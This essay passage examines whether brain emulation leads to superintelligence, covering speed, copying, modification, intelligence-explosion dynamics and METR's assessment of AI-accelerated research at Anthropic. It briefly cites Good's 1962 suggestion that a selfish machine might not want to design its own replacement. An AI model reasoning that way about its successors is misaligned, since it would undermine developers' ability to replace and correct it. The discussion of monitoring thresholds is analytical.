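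An accurate emulation would therefore very probably reach human level. Making it accurate is the hard part, and nobody has yet managed it even for a worm.

### Running it faster

Irving Good thought that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The owner of an emulation could spend the extra money running it faster, running a second copy, or changing it.

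In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. He writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Doubling the money spent on an emulation would at best double its speed, so it would do two days' work in one, and plenty of people are already twice as productive as their colleagues.

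Suppose an emulated engineer needs 10^17 operations per second to think at normal speed, which is within the range that Zanichelli and colleagues' figures imply. El Capitan could then run the engineer at up to 18 times normal speed. The engineer has a project that would take a person three years of thinking and two years of waiting while others build and test prototypes. At s times normal speed, the project takes 3/s + 2 years.

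| Speed of thought | El Capitans needed | Price of the hardware | Length of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.06 | $33 million | 5 years |
| Twice normal | 0.11 | $67 million | 3 years 6 months |
| 18 times | 1 | $600 million | 2 years 2 months |
| 1,000 times | 56 | $33 billion | 2 years and 1 day |
| A million times | 56,000 | $33 trillion | 2 years and 95 seconds |

The first 18-fold speedup saves almost three years, while a further 55,000-fold speedup saves only two months. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, raised this objection in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, arguing that nobody can cure a disease just by thinking about it, because cells and patients take time to respond. The objection is weaker for mathematics, which involves almost no waiting, so speed would help an emulated mathematician far more than an emulated biologist. Fast thinkers might also find ways to do fewer experiments,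 or do more of them in simulation.

Cost is also a problem. If El Capitan lasts five years and its 30 megawatts of electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about $146 million a year to own and run. Dividing by 18 gives about $8 million for each year of the engineer's thinking. Bowden's joke that there is an easier way to make human brains would apply until the price fell about a hundredfold.

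Communication between processors also limits how fast the simulation can run. A signal takes one or two thousandths of a second to pass between neighbouring neurons. At 1,000 times normal speed, the computer has one or two millionths of a second to deliver it, which is about how long a message takes to travel between processors in a supercomputer. At a million times normal speed, light would travel only about half a metre in the time available. Running at more than about 1,000 times normal speed would therefore need a different kind of machine, and a very compact one.

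### Making copies

The economist Robin Hanson expects copying to matter even more than speed. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy in which most workers are emulations of perhaps a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A typical emulation runs about 1,000 times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Yudkowsky points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the equations Hanson proposed for such an economy in 1998 include nobody smarter than the smartest existing person. The growth comes from turning computers directly into skilled labour.

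The great advantage of copying over hiring is that the training only has to happen once. Every human surgeon has to train for more than ten years, but once one emulated surgeon had been trained, anyone with enough hardware could run a thousand copies.

A thousand copies at normal speed need as much processing power as one copy at 1,000 times normal speed, but far more memory. At 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes each, they would fill the memory of several hundred El Capitans, although 56 could handle the processing. The copies would also begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so a thousand copies of one physicist would be less useful than a thousand different physicists.

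More researchers also don't bring proportionally faster progress. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Copied brains would face the same difficulty. If chip design keeps getting harder at the same rate over the next few decades, the first 18-fold increase in researchers would only keep progress at its present pace.

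A large, fast group of varied experts might still deserve to be called superintelligent. Bostrom calls this "collective superintelligence". If thousands of emulated scientists did a century's work in a few months, it would hardly matter that none was cleverer than Newton. But such a group would cost thousands of times as much as a single emulation, and Good allowed for only twice as much.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted in 1993 that speed alone could make a mind superintelligent. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. It probably wouldn't. Humans, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn and build on it, so a human mind might make a lot of progress in a thousand years at that speed. But if some ideas are beyond any human mind, a copied brain wouldn't reach them however fast it ran or however many copies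 were made.

### Changing a design that nobody understands

Spending twice as much could satisfy Good only if it produced a better mind. In 1962 he suggested letting the machine improve itself "by becoming larger", partly because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement.

Chalmers doubts that emulation leads to superintelligence on its own. He calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce greater intelligence. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Emulation has the same problem, because once the copy is accurate, a more accurate copy is no smarter. The makers of a deep-learning system, by contrast, can train it on more data, give it more weights or improve the training method, and they have done this many times.

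Some evidence suggests that a bigger brain would help. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky argues that successive gains in our ancestors' intelligence did not take longer and longer to evolve. But evolution changed the brain's wiring as well as its size, and size matters little among people. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined the available studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ.

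The makers of an emulation would also have to decide where to put the new neurons and what to connect them to. Doubling the number of neurons in the cortex and connecting the new ones at random might cause seizures. But unlike researchers working with biological brains, the makers could save a copy before each change and go back to it if something went wrong, so they could try many variations. They could also record the activity of every neuron, which nobody can do in a living person.

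But each trial takes time. Adding neurons to an adult copy might achieve little if the brain learns to use its cortex in childhood, so the makers might have to raise an enlarged copy from infancy. Twenty years of growing up would take 13 months at 18 times normal speed, and would test only one design. With thousands of possible changes that interact, trial and error could take a very long time without some theory of what each part is for.

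This weakens emulation's main attraction, which is that people could copy the brain without understanding it. They could reach human level that way, but would probably need to understand a good deal to go much further. An emulation might help them gain that understanding, but Schulman warns that it wouldn't do so automatically, since a perfect simulation of a falling apple would not have given Newton his laws.

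### Would the improvement continue?

Irving Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can, because each new machine could build a better one.

This conclusion needs another premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first, if it makes sense to put a number on intelligence. But if the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, no later machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Both sequences fit Good's premise that every machine can build a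 better one, but only the first leads to an explosion.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces on average k new ones, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. The shrinking gains in the example correspond to a k of 0.5. He argues that k would be high for AI, because an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and basic algorithms, whereas people have never been able to redesign their neurons. The argument for a low k is that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each further step. Nobody has measured k for machine intelligence, and neither argument settles its value.

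Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computers only get faster. Suppose emulated engineers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers, and they run on the faster machines after each doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the total never exceeds four years. But if manufacturing each new generation of chips also takes six months, ten doublings take about nine years, four for designing and five for manufacturing. Computers would still improve much faster than they ever have, but the pace would level off at about one doubling every six months.

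Whether an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much of the work has to wait for physical processes. The definition of such a machine does not guarantee an explosion.

### Which would come first?

Bostrom argues that research on emulation would probably produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation. To emulate a brain, researchers have to find out how its neurons compute and learn. Engineers could use part of that knowledge to build AI without waiting for a scan of a whole brain or a model of every type of cell, just as people built aeroplanes long before anyone could build an artificial bird.

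Hanson thinks emulation could come first. A programmer can move old software to a new computer by writing a program that imitates the old machine, without understanding the software. If researchers can imitate neurons in the same way, they need only learn what signals go in and out of each cell, and might finish before anyone works out the principles of intelligence. This is a good reason to expect emulation before AI that depends on a theory of intelligence, but a much weaker reason to expect it before AI made by training neural nets, which doesn't need such a theory either.

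AI development has followed neither of these arguments. Bostrom seems to have been right that something would overtake emulation, but it has mostly been deep learning, not the brain-inspired AI he described.

Forecasts for emulation vary widely:

| Forecaster | Forecast for human brain emulation |
|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | The end of the 2030s, which he called a conservative projection |
| Anders Sandberg, 2014 | A median of around 2060, from a model that combined guesses about scanning, computing and neuroscience |
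| Robin Hanson, 2016 | Within about a century |
| Maximilian Schons, a lead author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, writing in 2026 | Probably in the next few decades |

All four take emulation more seriously than most people do, and Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found estimates like Kurzweil's too optimistic. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation was among the choices of 46 per cent of respondents who had attended conferences on general AI, but of none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

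Even the earliest of these dates leaves deep learning more than a decade to get there first. AI forecasts can be just as wrong. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. But deep-learning systems already do much of what people hoped emulations would do. According to the podcast host Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app. A year later AI had helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Emulation could now come first only if AI progress stopped for decades while brain mapping continued.

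### Has Good's feedback loop begun?

AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence of how much this helps. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

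Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one index. From October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

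*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old rate without that assistance. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with an older model a few months earlier. They may be exaggerating, but their rating can also be consistent with the lower figure. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, all the work together would take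 about half as long. The other 45 per cent, perhaps waiting for experiments to run, would limit any further gain, just as the prototypes limited the emulated engineer.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that each researcher's output had at least doubled if the code was as good and as concise as before. That is a large assumption, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

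METR's result also calls for caution. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a program can mark, not to messier work. METR also warned that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster.

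Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

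The exact figure matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In the public version of a report in August, the company said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

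A weak form of Good's loop has therefore probably begun, at least at this company. AI helps people build better AI, which then helps them more. Good imagined the explosion starting with a machine that surpasses everyone, but Chalmers noted that the process could in principle start below human level, and it seems to be doing so. But people still direct the research, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

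Good's stronger claim was that the process would keep accelerating, and one doubling cannot show that. After the pace of progress rises from 1 to 2, it could go on to 2.5 and 2.75, with the gains shrinking each time, or to 4 and 8, with the gains growing. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the gains will not shrink, which is in dispute.

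People may also deliberately slow the loop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon. He said Anthropic would delay training its next base model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay. Even if Anthropic keeps its word, two weeks per model would hardly affect a cycle that takes months, though it would matter more in a shorter cycle.

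### Is AI bringing emulation closer?

AI has already made brain mapping much faster by tracing neurons, and better software could remove most of the remaining proofreading. Proofreading a mouse brain at the male fly team's pace would take 18,000 person-years, which would cost $1.8 billion at $100,000 per person-year. Imaging would add $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion. If AI did all the proofreading for free, the total would fall by between a third and nearly three quarters.

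For a human brain, free proofreading would save about $2.3 trillion but leave an imaging bill of $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion. AI can help reduce that bill too. In 2023 Yaron Meirovitch and colleagues described an electron microscope that scans tissue quickly, uses a neural net to find the places where tracing would probably fail, and rescans only those places slowly. They estimated that this could make imaging up to seven times faster. If the cost also fell sevenfold, imaging would still cost at least $240 billion. Researchers would also still need experiments on living neurons to learn how the cells behave, and those experiments can't run faster than the neurons themselves.

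METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, but nobody seems to have done the same for neuroscience as a whole. The speedup is probably smaller in neuroscience, because an AI researcher can test an idea on a computer within hours, while a neuroscientist may have to breed mice first. If so, emulation will arrive sooner because of AI but is still falling further behind deep learning. A much more capable AI might invent a far cheaper way to scan a brain, but then emulation would not have come first.
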